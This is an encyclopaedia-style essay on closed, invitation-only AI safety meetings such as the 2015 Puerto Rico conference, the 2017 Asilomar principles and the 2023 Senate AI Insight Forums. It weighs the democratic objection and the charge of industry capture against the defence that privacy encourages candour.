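# Closed, invitation-only meetings in AI safety: the criticisms and the defence

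## The meetings in dispute and the ways a meeting can be closed

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects (existential risk). Much of what the field presents as its agreed view began at meetings that the press and public could not attend. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit founded the year before, brought AI researchers and company founders to Puerto Rico. Its 2017 conference at Asilomar, in California, ended with a set of principles for AI. In 2023 the US Senate heard technology executives in private forums, and the British government hosted ministers and companies at Bletchley Park. Two more meetings followed in 2026: the Summit on Existential Security, for people who work on existential risk, and a meeting in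 New Orleans that produced a "Pro-Human" declaration.

Most of these meetings produced a consensus document, meaning a statement, declaration or set of principles that its sponsors present as the participants' shared view. Critics object to who attended and to the authority claimed for the documents. Defenders reply that people speak candidly only in small private groups. Both sides use the word "closed", but they often mean different things by it.

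### Five choices behind one word

An organiser who closes a meeting makes up to five separate choices, and none of them settles the others.

The most obvious way to close a meeting is to restrict who attends. A meeting is invitation-only if the organisers choose the participants and nobody else has a right to apply or register. Strictly, it is closed if the press and public may not attend, whatever the organisers publish afterwards. A parliamentary committee picks its witnesses and then broadcasts what they say, so its hearing is invitation-only without being closed. If a trade association admits any member to its annual meeting but keeps reporters out, the meeting is closed but not invitation-only.

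Organisers also decide what participants may repeat and whether they may name the speaker. They decide whether to publish the guest list. A published list lets outsiders check who was missing, even if there is no record of what was said. Someone also has to write the final text, and much of the power in doing so lies in agenda-setting, which means deciding which questions and options come up for discussion rather than deciding the outcome. Guests who are given a finished draft and an afternoon to amend it can soften a sentence more easily than they can add a subject the drafters left out.

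### The Chatham House Rule

Several AI safety meetings have adopted the Chatham House Rule to govern how participants may quote one another. Chatham House, a London foreign-affairs institute, devised the Rule in 1927. In its current wording, the Rule can apply to all or part of a meeting. Participants "are free to use the information received", but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of "any other participant".

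Suppose a researcher tells such a meeting that her company cut short its safety tests before a launch. Another guest may publish the next day that at least one AI company has cut its safety tests short, and may say the news came from a private meeting. But that guest must not name the researcher or her employer, or reveal that she attended.

"Off the record" is a stricter arrangement, which Chatham House keeps for events where the Rule gives too little protection. If the meeting were off the record in the sense journalists usually mean, the guest in the example could publish nothing. The current wording of the Rule lets participants say that a meeting took place, where it was held and what it was about. Under the older wording used by Chatham House (2001), they could not even mention that they had received the information at one of the institute's meetings.

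Chatham House normally holds its own events on the record and invokes the Rule only occasionally. Dutton (2018), in *The Chatham House Rule Should be the Exception*, complained that other bodies now apply it routinely. He pointed out that one of its central purposes was to increase transparency by freeing officials to speak. On that view, an organiser who uses the Rule to withhold information is working against its purpose.

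The clause about "any other participant" causes the most trouble in practice. The Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule* (2024), an explainer for an industry conference that follows Chatham House's own guidance, tells organisers not to circulate the participant list beyond the participants, though they may sometimes need to name speakers to publicise an event. Scott Garrabrant, in *On the Chatham House Rule*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that many guests at such events did not know the Rule covered who attended. He had broken it himself by forwarding his wife a logistics email that showed every attendee's address. He proposed that guests who want their presence kept secret should ask for it, and that everyone else's attendance should be public. Some readers replied that he took the Rule far more literally than intended. Chatham House can discipline its own members for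 a breach, but many other organisations have no penalty, so there the Rule depends on guests feeling morally bound by it.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan. About 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics attended, according to the institute's year-end newsletter, *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (Conn, 2015). The scientific organising committee consisted of six academics, four Google employees and one Microsoft employee. Three of the Google employees were founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought the year before. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, supported the conference along with the institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

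The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the organisers admitted no media because they wanted "candid and constructive discussions". The programme had five sessions of three hours each. The first was an overview, and the next three covered the economic impact of AI, when and how human-level AI might arrive, and the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI able to improve itself could far surpass human ability. The last session, on law and ethics, covered military systems, liability and criminal uses of AI in a single morning. It opened with the question of how legislation could "best protect the AI industry and consumers", and Google's general counsel sat on the panel. This does not show that anyone steered the discussion towards a company's interest, but the programme does show how much an organiser decides before the first guest speaks,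 since two of the four themed sessions went to human-level AI and what might come after it.

Afterwards, the institute published a participant list with biographies and a group photograph with 79 names beneath it. Most speakers posted their talks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), and the programme links to slides for 13 of the 17 talks it lists. The other four talks were given by two law professors, Ryan Calo and David Vladeck, and two company leaders, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk, who may not have used slides. An outsider can therefore reconstruct who came and what most speakers prepared, but not what was said in the panel discussions or in the breakout sessions on the beach, which took up more than two hours on each of the two full days. If anyone in San Juan changed their mind or raised an objection that was rejected, it probably happened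 in those discussions.

The conference's main product was a document on research priorities, with an open letter that endorsed it and called for work to make AI more robust and beneficial. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), an Oxford research centre, recorded that the letter circulated at the conference. According to Conn, "essentially everyone" there had signed by the end, thousands more signed later, and Musk announced a $10 million donation for the kind of research the document recommended.

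Conn presented the signatures as a turning point, since few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before. The near-unanimity at the meeting is weak evidence of one, because the organisers had picked everyone present, and the guests included Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for years. The later signatures count for more, because they came from people the organisers had not invited. But those signatories were self-selected, and a call for research to make AI beneficial is easy to sign.

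The institute announced that the conference would follow "Chatham House Rules", which it explained as meaning that nobody's talks or statements would be shared further without that person's permission. This is stricter than the actual Rule, under which a guest could have published any argument from San Juan as long as no name was attached. The organisers were looser about the guest list, publishing names that Chatham House's guidance says to withhold. The combination is easy to defend, since it let the public know who attended while protecting what they said, but anyone relying on the label alone would have misunderstood both parts of the arrangement.

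### Six meetings compared

The later meetings combined the five choices differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* page describes its expert conferences, including the 2017 one at Asilomar, as "invite-only". Asilomar ran under what the Future of Life Institute (2017) called a "FrieNDA", a pun on non-disclosure agreement, and the organisers posted recordings and slides only with each speaker's approval. According to the institute, the organisers compiled a list of candidate principles and surveyed the guests about it before the meeting.

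The Summit on Existential Security is the least publicly documented of the six meetings. Its organisers summarised the guests' opinions in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026). In the comments, one reader said they had searched for the event and found nothing else, and asked what it was. Another replied that the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, runs it for leaders in the field.

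Nguyen (2026) gives the fullest account of the New Orleans meeting in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reporting that guests learned who else was coming only when they walked in. She placed the meeting in early January, while the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) carries the dates 26 to 28 January. The drafting had begun earlier. The institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), described several in-person workshops before the coalition met to ratify the text.

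| Meeting | Who could attend | Who could listen | Rule on quoting | Guest list | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, 2015 | About 80 invited experts and industry leaders | Guests only, no media | Nothing shared without the speaker's permission | Published | Open letter and research priorities, circulated at the meeting |
| Asilomar, 2017 | More than 100 invited guests | Guests; recordings later | "FrieNDA"; speaker's approval for recordings and slides | Published | Organisers' draft list, revised with guests |
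| First Senate forum, 2023 | Senators and some 20 invited guests | No press or public | Guests free to talk to reporters afterwards | Published beforehand | No joint text; four senators issued a policy roadmap in 2024 |
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Governments, companies and other bodies invited by the UK | Reporters on site but outside the roundtables | Public speeches on the record; official summaries of roundtables | Organisations published | Declaration agreed by governments |
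| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | Invited leaders in existential-risk work | Guests only | Survey comments published without names | Not published | Organisers' summary of a survey and of guests' memos |
| New Orleans, 2026 | About 90 invited guests, none from the AI industry | Guests only | Chatham House Rule | Private, though signatories' names are public | Drafted in earlier workshops, ratified by the guests |

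All six meetings were invitation-only and kept the public out of the working discussions, but how secret a meeting was is a poor guide to how broad it was. The Senate forum had the best-known guest list and the lightest restriction on talking, yet critics attacked it for who was on the list. The New Orleans meeting was more secretive, keeping its guests' names private and using the Chatham House Rule, but those guests ranged from trade unionists to conservative Christians.

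Governments, most of which answer to voters, agreed the Bletchley declaration. At the other meetings, in Puerto Rico, Asilomar and New Orleans, a private organisation convened the drafters, and the text had only the authority of its signatories.

The criticisms concern different columns of the table. The democratic objection is that a self-chosen group of experts has no mandate to write rules for everyone else, however sensible the rules, and its standard example is the Asilomar principles. Other critics object that billionaires and company leaders set the terms of discussion, above all at the Senate forums. Researchers in AI ethics, who concentrate on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse, object that organisers passed them over, along with workers and people from the Global South (the lower-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific). This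 complaint was loudest around Bletchley. Critics of the survey from the Summit on Existential Security point to a selection effect, a distortion caused by how the people in a sample were chosen. They argue that when a small network invites people who share its outlook and polls them, the results mostly reflect whom it invited, even if it reports them as the view of the field's leaders.

The defence is mainly about who may listen and who may quote. Its supporters argue that people who represent a company, a government or a church will admit doubts and give ground only in a small group whose members will not repeat their words under their names. The New Orleans meeting, where political opponents approved a common text within days, is a recent case in its favour. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during a New Delhi summit for which Indian officials expected a quarter of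 a million people, offers partial support because it rated smaller and regional gatherings a better prospect for finding solutions. But a small meeting need not be private, and an organiser who wants candour could keep the Chatham House Rule for the discussion while inviting more widely and publishing the draft text for comment.

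## The democratic objection and the Asilomar conferences

The democratic objection is that experts have no mandate to write everyone else's rules, however well the organisers choose their guests. Scholars of science policy developed this objection in writing about genetic engineering, before anyone applied it to AI. They criticise the Asilomar model, in which experts in a technology meet privately, agree on rules for their own work and present them to the public.

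The name comes from a 1975 meeting of biologists at the same conference centre where the Future of Life Institute hosted its guests in 2017. People who worried about AI already knew the precedent. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) is a case study of the biologists' meeting, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

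### The biologists' meeting of 1975

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different species and put the resulting recombinant DNA into living cells. In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues proposed to insert genes from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a human gut bacterium. Other scientists feared that a bacterium carrying dangerous genes might escape from a laboratory. In 1974 Berg and ten other researchers signed a letter asking for a voluntary moratorium on the riskiest experiments, as Clark (2025) recounts in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*.

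The following February about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, spent four days at Asilomar working out how to lift the moratorium. They settled on containment, using physical barriers in the laboratory and host organisms that could not survive outside it. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, turned the recommendations into guidelines for the recombinant DNA research it funded. Blue and Hogan (2024) tell this history in *Getting democracy wrong*, a critique of the 2017 AI conference.

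The 1975 meeting was invitation-only but not closed, because journalists attended. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) praises one journalist's account for Rolling Stone, and notes that scientists from Merck, General Electric and other companies also came. Reporters could watch the biologists make their rules, whereas no press could watch the meeting in Puerto Rico 40 years later. Senator Edward Kennedy still objected, because his complaint was about who took part in the decision, and the presence of a few reporters did not change that. In a remark quoted in a talk on gene editing (Hurlbut, 2019), he said the questions at Asilomar went far beyond the scientists' technical competence: "they were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

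Berg always regarded the meeting as a success, which he credited to its narrow focus on plausible risks that technical experts could address. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, also claimed that the meeting had opened an exceptional era of public discussion of science policy.

### What the 1975 agenda left out

Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015) made the objection most fully in *CRISPR Democracy*. American science academies were then planning a summit on CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of editing genes, and had cited Asilomar as a precedent. Jasanoff and her colleagues praised scientists for urging restraint, but argued that the human genome belongs to every member of the species, so decisions about altering it must answer to all of humanity.

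According to the democratic objection, experts can end up governing even when nobody acts in bad faith. The scientists first narrow the discussion to the risks they know best. Once only technical questions remain, other people have little choice but to defer to them. If somebody later raises a wider question, the scientists take it as a sign that the public does not understand the science. By then the scientists have already made the important choice by setting the agenda, before anyone votes on a rule.

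The organisers of the 1975 conference kept biosecurity and ethics off the agenda. Participants did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, because they felt unable to assess or manage the risks reliably. Nobody discussed who would own the technology or how it might affect farmers. When companies began selling genetically modified crops, people fought over these same subjects. Protesters destroyed research plots, consumers organised boycotts and governments restricted imports.

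*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) concludes that self-regulation may win scientists public acquiescence and autonomy in the short run, but that it has bred "reactive distrust". In an earlier opinion piece, Scientific American's *Should We Alter the Human Genome?*, Hurlbut stated the underlying principle more bluntly, arguing that no institution in a democratic society governs itself and that science should be no exception. That is too sweeping, because doctors and lawyers regulate much of their own work. But they do so under powers that legislatures gave them and can take back, and the biologists of 1975 had no such powers.

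Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies science policy at the University of Michigan, examined the same history from a non-Western perspective. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), she argued that the conference reinforced the ideas that only people with the relevant scientific expertise should guide regulation and that physical risks should be the main concern. Governments and civil society groups in the Global South saw other problems, including the patents on genetically modified crops. Some countries imposed moratoria or bans, but Western scientists dismissed their reasons.

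The exclusions at the four-day Asilomar meeting cannot fully explain the dispute over genetically modified crops, because the same meeting lay behind medical biotechnology, which Jasanoff and her colleagues acknowledge won more political acceptance. No one can show that a broader group in 1975 would have foreseen the dispute two decades ahead. But the history does show that the experts' list of risks had large gaps in the areas they knew least about.

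*Trust in Science*, a paper on the proposed ban on editing human embryos, quotes Berg's later admission that researchers feared public debate would bring "crippling restrictions". The debate took place anyway, in town meetings, state legislatures and Congress. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) studied the local rules that followed around Boston, now home to the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and found that they had enabled the industry rather than hindered research. Boston's universities are unusual, however, so other regions may have fared differently.

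In February 2000 Alexander Capron, a lawyer and medical ethicist, brought many of the original organisers back to Asilomar, along with philosophers, historians and government officials. Davatelis (1999) had called in The Scientist for a meeting that would include the lay public, but then learned that the early plans were for an "invitational gathering". The participants were again a selected group, and they agreed, including those who had helped to create the 1975 model, that it was no longer suitable. Opinion on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus, and the dispute over genetically modified food had shown that scientists' assurances about safety did not settle people's commercial and ethical worries.

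Krieger's *Genetic researchers cite specter of profits* (2000) reported that the ageing pioneers were also warning about firms' need to earn profits and the pressure on researchers to compete. Capron later recalled a consensus that the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because its organisers deliberately restricted it to safety. In an article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), he called a group dominated by scientists "too self-interested and unrepresentative" for the wider issues. Critics of the model had been making this point since the 1970s, but it carries more weight coming from a meeting full of the people who ran the original one.

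### How the Future of Life Institute arrived at 23 principles

The January 2017 AI conference addressed the wider issues. Its organisers wanted to "discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist", and the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how they went about it.

The organisers compiled a long list of opinions from existing reports on how to manage AI, looked for overlaps, and condensed them into a set of draft principles. They surveyed their guests on the draft before the meeting and revised it heavily after the guests suggested improvements and additions.

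At Asilomar, the participants split into small groups to discuss the revised list. The groups wrote several new principles and reworded others, and in several cases they proposed competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on every version. The final list included only principles that at least 90% of them supported, which left 23. Five concern research, 13 concern ethics and values, and five concern longer-term issues such as superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

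Afterwards the Future of Life Institute opened the principles for signature on its website, where outsiders could endorse them but no longer change them. The site now shows 5,720 names.

The process was more careful than the phrase "private meeting" suggests. The guests had real power over the text, and the source material was already public. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended and signed, told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that he supported the list because it was "something like a meta-analysis" of proposals by Stanford, the White House and others.

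The 90% rule, however, measured agreement only among people whom the organisers had picked, as did the signatures gathered at the Puerto Rico meeting. The high threshold probably also favoured general wording, because specific commitments give people more to object to. Lin remarked of the principle on safety, "Who can object to the safety one?" The principle on weapons says that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided", but does not specify who should do what to avoid it.

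Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but told the institute that one of them bothered him. It advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because there is no consensus. Weld agreed with this as a scientist, but he thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He feared that this would distract people from nearer problems such as job losses or terrorists' use of AI.

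Lin questioned the principle that efforts against catastrophic risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Lin warned that this calculation can mislead, because if the harm is large enough, the product stays large even when the probability is tiny. He also thought that the principles on beneficial research and shared benefit were implicitly based on consequentialism, the theory that only outcomes make actions right or wrong, and so left too little room for rights and duties.

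To its credit, the institute published both men's reservations itself. But someone who reads only the list sees 23 principles stated without qualification and the number of signatures.

In February 2025 some 300 people, including activists, artists and members of Indigenous communities, came to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the biologists' meeting. The organisers used a quite different threshold, publishing any statement that about 30 participants, or 10%, would sign. Cobb, who took part, reports that 27 statements passed, some radical and some technical. Readers could see what different factions wanted, but the meeting as a whole had no single position to offer a government. Even with such a broad guest list, participants barely touched some of the most contentious subjects in biology, including the genetic modification of human embryos. Cobb says the organisers had not wanted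 these omissions.

### The charges against the AI conference

Ten months after the 2017 meeting, two scholars raised the democratic objection with the Future of Life Institute on its podcast, in the episode *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017). Stilgoe, who teaches science policy at University College London, said that scientists who gather to assess risks typically frame them in ways that lead to technical solutions. In discussions of superintelligence, he said, the proposed solution is normally more AI, supplied by engineers rather than politicians. He wanted people to treat the direction of a technology as a political question, open to democratic argument.

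Maynard, a physicist who runs a risk laboratory at Arizona State University, described technologists who worried about AI but were convinced they could solve the problems without telling anybody. They feared that the public would stop their research if it knew. Berg said something similar about the biologists. Maynard thought the fear was exaggerated, because most people who hear about a new technology find it interesting and get on with their lives. He thought they become angry when they learn later that somebody hid a danger from them. Both men were speaking of technologists in general, and neither offered evidence about what had happened at Asilomar.

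Blue and Hogan address the conference directly, accusing the institute of using the Asilomar model to promote longtermism, restrict public engagement and entrench industry's control over AI.

Some of their facts need correcting. They say that more than 1,000 people attended, but the encyclopaedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* and other accounts give a little over 100. They may have mistaken the number of AI researchers who signed the principles, which the institute's page once put at 1,200, for the number of guests. The mistake weakens their case, because a meeting of 100 is far more exclusive than one of 1,000. They also say that much of the programme dealt with ways to circumvent regulation, but the session on law that they quote was about how to update legal systems and treaties to be "more fair, ethical, and efficient" and to keep pace with AI.

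Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Blue and Hogan argue that the conference made this view more respectable and drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. They can point to speakers such as Nick Bostrom, and to the principle on expected impact, which permits the kind of calculation that worried Lin. Weld's complaint, which came from an insider, also supports them. But 18 of the 23 principles fall outside the long-term section and cover matters such as personal privacy, explanations for automated decisions in court, and a fair share of the wealth that AI creates. A person may also fear human extinction for the sake of people alive now, without holding any view about the far future. The list included long-term risks among other concerns and fell well short of a longtermist programme.

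The criticism about public engagement is better founded. The institute released the principles and many of the talks, but Blue and Hogan observe that the wider public had no chance to shape the agenda or the discussion. They also name prominent AI ethics researchers who were missing, a complaint that has its own literature. The text of the principles also supports their criticism. None of the 23 proposes a new law or public consultation. Legal reform appears only as a topic for funded research, and the one principle about government calls for "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policymakers.

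On industry, they contrast the publicly funded biologists of 1975 with the wealthy donors and technology companies of 2017. This contrast is too simple, because Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic techniques of recombinant DNA in November 1974, three months before the biologists met. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a history of the patent, states that Berg already knew of the effort. Cobb writes that the news had horrified Berg, and that if it had come out by the time of the meeting, people would have seen self-regulation as a way of getting rich quickly.

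Blue and Hogan's better evidence is Berg's 2008 warning that scientists from public institutions should work out regulation with the public as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Corporate scientists arguably dominated AI by 2017, when research leaders from Google DeepMind, Facebook and Apple endorsed the Asilomar principles. So by Berg's test the Asilomar model was unsuitable for AI. That does not prove that the 2017 conference gave companies control they would otherwise have lacked, and Blue and Hogan identify no regulation that it prevented or weakened.

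### Whether a text that binds nobody needs a mandate

Taken away from its examples, the democratic objection has four premises:

1. Rules for a powerful technology settle questions of value as well as fact, such as which risks are acceptable and who should benefit.
2. People who must live with the answers are entitled to a say in them, in person or through representatives, and this includes a say in which questions come up.
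3. A private meeting of the technology's developers gives nobody else that say, while the developers have a stake of their own in the result.
4. What the meeting agrees goes on to shape the rules that everyone lives under.

If all four are true, developers should not write the rules privately, and their agreement gives the result no authority over anyone else.

Berg's defence of the 1975 meeting casts doubt on the first premise, because if a meeting keeps to laboratory safety, its questions are mostly factual and experts are the right people to answer them. That defence does not apply to the 2017 principles, which deal with human dignity, shared prosperity and the common good. The third premise, however, is too strong for the 2017 meeting. The guests included economists, ethicists and Anthony Romero, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union, so developers were not the only people in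 the room, although nobody outside the meeting had chosen any of the guests.

Defenders of such meetings make their strongest case against the fourth premise. They can argue that the principles need no mandate because they bind nobody. Churches, trade unions and professional societies routinely publish statements without asking the public's permission, and a democracy that required them to ask would be worse. Elected representatives are free to ignore such statements. The institute acknowledged in 2018 that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

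This is correct about coercion, but the fourth premise is about influence, and a text that is voluntary when published can later become a requirement. The biologists' 1975 recommendations were also voluntary until the National Institutes of Health made them part of its funding rules in 1976.

The AI principles had less influence than that, but the California legislature endorsed them within two years. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018), a legislative tracking page, records that the resolution had 73 sponsors and passed the Assembly on 25 June 2018 and the Senate on 30 August. The resolution's text, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), reproduces all 23 principles and supports them as "guiding values" for developing AI and "related public policy". The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called this a historic step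 and encouraged other governments to follow.

One can read the episode in the institute's favour. Elected legislators approved a private proposal without a single "no" vote, which gave it some of the mandate it had lacked. Ideas from outside government ordinarily enter politics this way.

Two details weaken this reading. The resolution says that "AI researchers, economists, legal scholars, ethicists, and philosophers" met at Asilomar, but does not say that the organisers had chosen them or that company leaders were among them. The legislature also adopted the list unchanged, so anything the guests had left out in 2017, such as a role for the public, was still missing.

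Five years later a nearly identical resolution got even less scrutiny. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) shows that no organisation registered support or opposition, and the committee put the measure on its consent calendar, which is for uncontested business. Its staff nevertheless suggested that lawmakers use the principles when deciding AI policy. Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) records a 74 to 0 vote in the Assembly, then a referral to a Senate committee and no later action.

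Resolutions of this kind express an opinion and create no duties, so they are not regulation. There is no sign that either resolution changed a Californian law.

The institute also used the principles in its own campaigns. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. As Blue and Hogan point out, the letter cited the "widely-endorsed" Asilomar principles near its beginning. It quoted the principle that advanced AI "should be planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources", and complained that this was not happening. The letter thus judged the laboratories by a sentence that guests had approved at a private meeting in 2017. It drew more than 31,000 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused, which supports the claim that the principles bind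 nobody. The letter is also hard to reconcile with the charge that the institute's purpose was to protect industry, since it asked companies to pause the work they most wanted to do.

The reply therefore works for a group that publishes its members' opinions and claims nothing more, but it weakens as the group claims more influence for the text. The Future of Life Institute describes the principles as "broadly recognized as formative to many subsequent AI ethics and governance efforts". The institute has an interest in believing this, and the principles' effects are harder to measure than their endorsements. But if the description is accurate, the fourth premise is true, and the institute cannot answer the democratic objection by saying that the text has no force.

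The institute has more recently granted part of the second premise as well. In September 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". The 23 principles of 2017 said that superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals", but they gave the public no part in deciding whether anyone should build it.

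## The objection that billionaires and company leaders set the terms

The US Senate, unlike the guests at Asilomar, had an elected mandate, so when it held private meetings on AI in 2023, critics objected instead that senators were taking advice, out of public view, from people with a great deal of money at stake. They feared capture, in which a public process is bent to serve the firms or donors it should oversee.

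The charge of capture combines three claims: rich people and company leaders dominated the meetings, their attendance gave them influence over what happened next, and they used that influence for their own benefit. Showing that billionaires dominated the meetings is not enough to establish capture, because it leaves the other two claims unproven.

### Who advised the Senate

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, announced a series of "AI Insight Forums", arguing that ordinary committee hearings were not enough to deal with AI. He hosted them with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The first was held on 13 September.

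VentureBeat published the list of 22 guests. Twelve led, had led or had helped to found technology companies, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Bill Gates. Two more headed trade associations, for aerospace and film. The other eight were three union leaders, the heads of two civil rights groups, and three people who study or campaign about the social effects of technology. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit critical of the technology industry, put the guests' combined wealth at $550 billion (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*). She doubted that such a group could represent the wider public.

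Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion. The hosts invited all 100 senators, and more than 60 came, but they could submit questions only in writing. The hosts kept out the press and the public.

Elizabeth Warren, a member of Schumer's own leadership team, attended the forum but called the arrangement "just plain wrong" in NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*. She said billionaires wanted to shape the rules so they would keep dominating the industry. In the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023), she said senators already had a proper place to hear from them in hearings, where witnesses sometimes testify under oath and have to answer hard questions. Josh Hawley, a Republican, called the forum a "giant cocktail party for big tech" and did not attend.

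Schumer replied that Congress needed help from the people who build AI as well as from their critics, and that the usual committees would still write any law. His model was the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American chip factories. Rounds said that keeping the cameras out would prevent "grandstanding" and make senators comfortable asking about a subject they might not know well. That reason doesn't fit the first forum well, where senators could not ask anything aloud.

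Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, offered a better defence. Leaders of Microsoft and OpenAI had already testified in public before his subcommittee, so the forum was not the only place where senators met these companies. Young challenged Warren and Hawley to name the experts they thought were missing.

Fourteen of the 22 guests at the first forum were company leaders or came from their trade associations, so the claim that they dominated it is numerically true. But Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher on algorithmic bias and the only academic there, said the organisers had taken "a lot of care" to make the conversation as balanced as it could be.

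The series as a whole was broader. It had nine sessions and 165 guests, according to Fortune (2023). *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) shows that 44 of the 108 guests at the first six sessions came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (which here included unions and think tanks) and 14 from universities. At the session on work, five of the 15 guests were union leaders and four came from the technology industry.

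These totals make the organisers look better than they should, because the sessions were not equally important. The first had twice as much time as the second and drew about two-thirds of the Senate, whereas only two senators joined the hosts for any part of the eighth. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who spoke at the fourth, was glad that later guest lists were more varied but unhappy that the most visible session had been unbalanced. The ninth, on national security, was also unbalanced. Two of its 21 guests came from civil liberties groups and one from a union. Three guests from the first session returned for it: Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive; Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir; and the head of the aerospace association.

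### What the advice changed

After the first forum, Schumer told reporters that he had asked everyone in the room whether government should play a part in regulating AI, and that they had all raised their hands. He cited the vote again at the second forum. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor and a guest at the second forum, thought the vote was useful because it settled whether government should have a role, leaving only the questions of what to regulate and how.

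But a company can easily agree that government has a role and then oppose every rule proposed. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told The Washington Times (2023) that he had not heard much at the first forum about what the rules might be. Musk said afterward that Congress was not ready to make rules.

The executives disagreed on particular rules. Microsoft supported licensing, under which developers would need government permission for some AI systems, while IBM opposed it. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, planned to tell senators that licences would "inevitably favor large, well-funded incumbents", according to Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023). Zuckerberg argued for open models, which anyone may download and adapt. He, Altman and Gates differed over how dangerous such models were, as Engadget's *AI tech leaders make all the right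 noises* noted.

These disputes make it hard to believe that a united industry gave the Senate its policy. But competitors can still want some of the same things, including public money. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, told Miller that industry guests at the second forum had focused on research funding, and that this seemed to resonate with Schumer.

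The ninth forum is the clearest example of agenda-setting, though Schumer set the agenda, not the companies that benefited from it. He opened by stressing competition with China and put the first few questions to Schmidt. Most of the industry guests then asked the government to spend more. Matthew Biggs, president of a union for engineers and technical workers, objected that they were discussing billions of dollars of taxpayers' money, which needed strict oversight. According to Miller, the guests spent little time on whether the government should expand military AI at all, or on the dangers of doing so.

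Schumer had promised legislation within "months", according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation*. In May 2024 the four hosts published a policy roadmap instead. Swipe Insight's *US Senate AI Group Releases Roadmap for AI Policy* (2024) lists privacy, intellectual property, support for innovation and the military's access to AI among the roadmap's themes. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who had been a guest at the second forum, told Tech Policy Press that a "year-long, closed-door process" had produced a text stripped of corporate accountability and of protections for basic rights.

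No comprehensive AI law followed. This fits the theory of capture, since companies that wanted no rules got none, but divisions in Congress explain it at least as well as who was invited. A divided Congress rarely regulates technology, whoever advises it and wherever they meet. It had also failed to regulate social media, despite calling the companies' executives to public hearings. Hawley and Blumenthal worked out their own licensing plan alongside open hearings, and it did not become law either.

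### Musk's $10 million

Money is easier to trace than advice. Ten days after the Puerto Rico conference ended, CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre that had supported the meeting and had Musk as an adviser, announced his $10 million gift. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the open letter from the conference had persuaded him to give. He said that leading AI researchers considered safety important and that he agreed.

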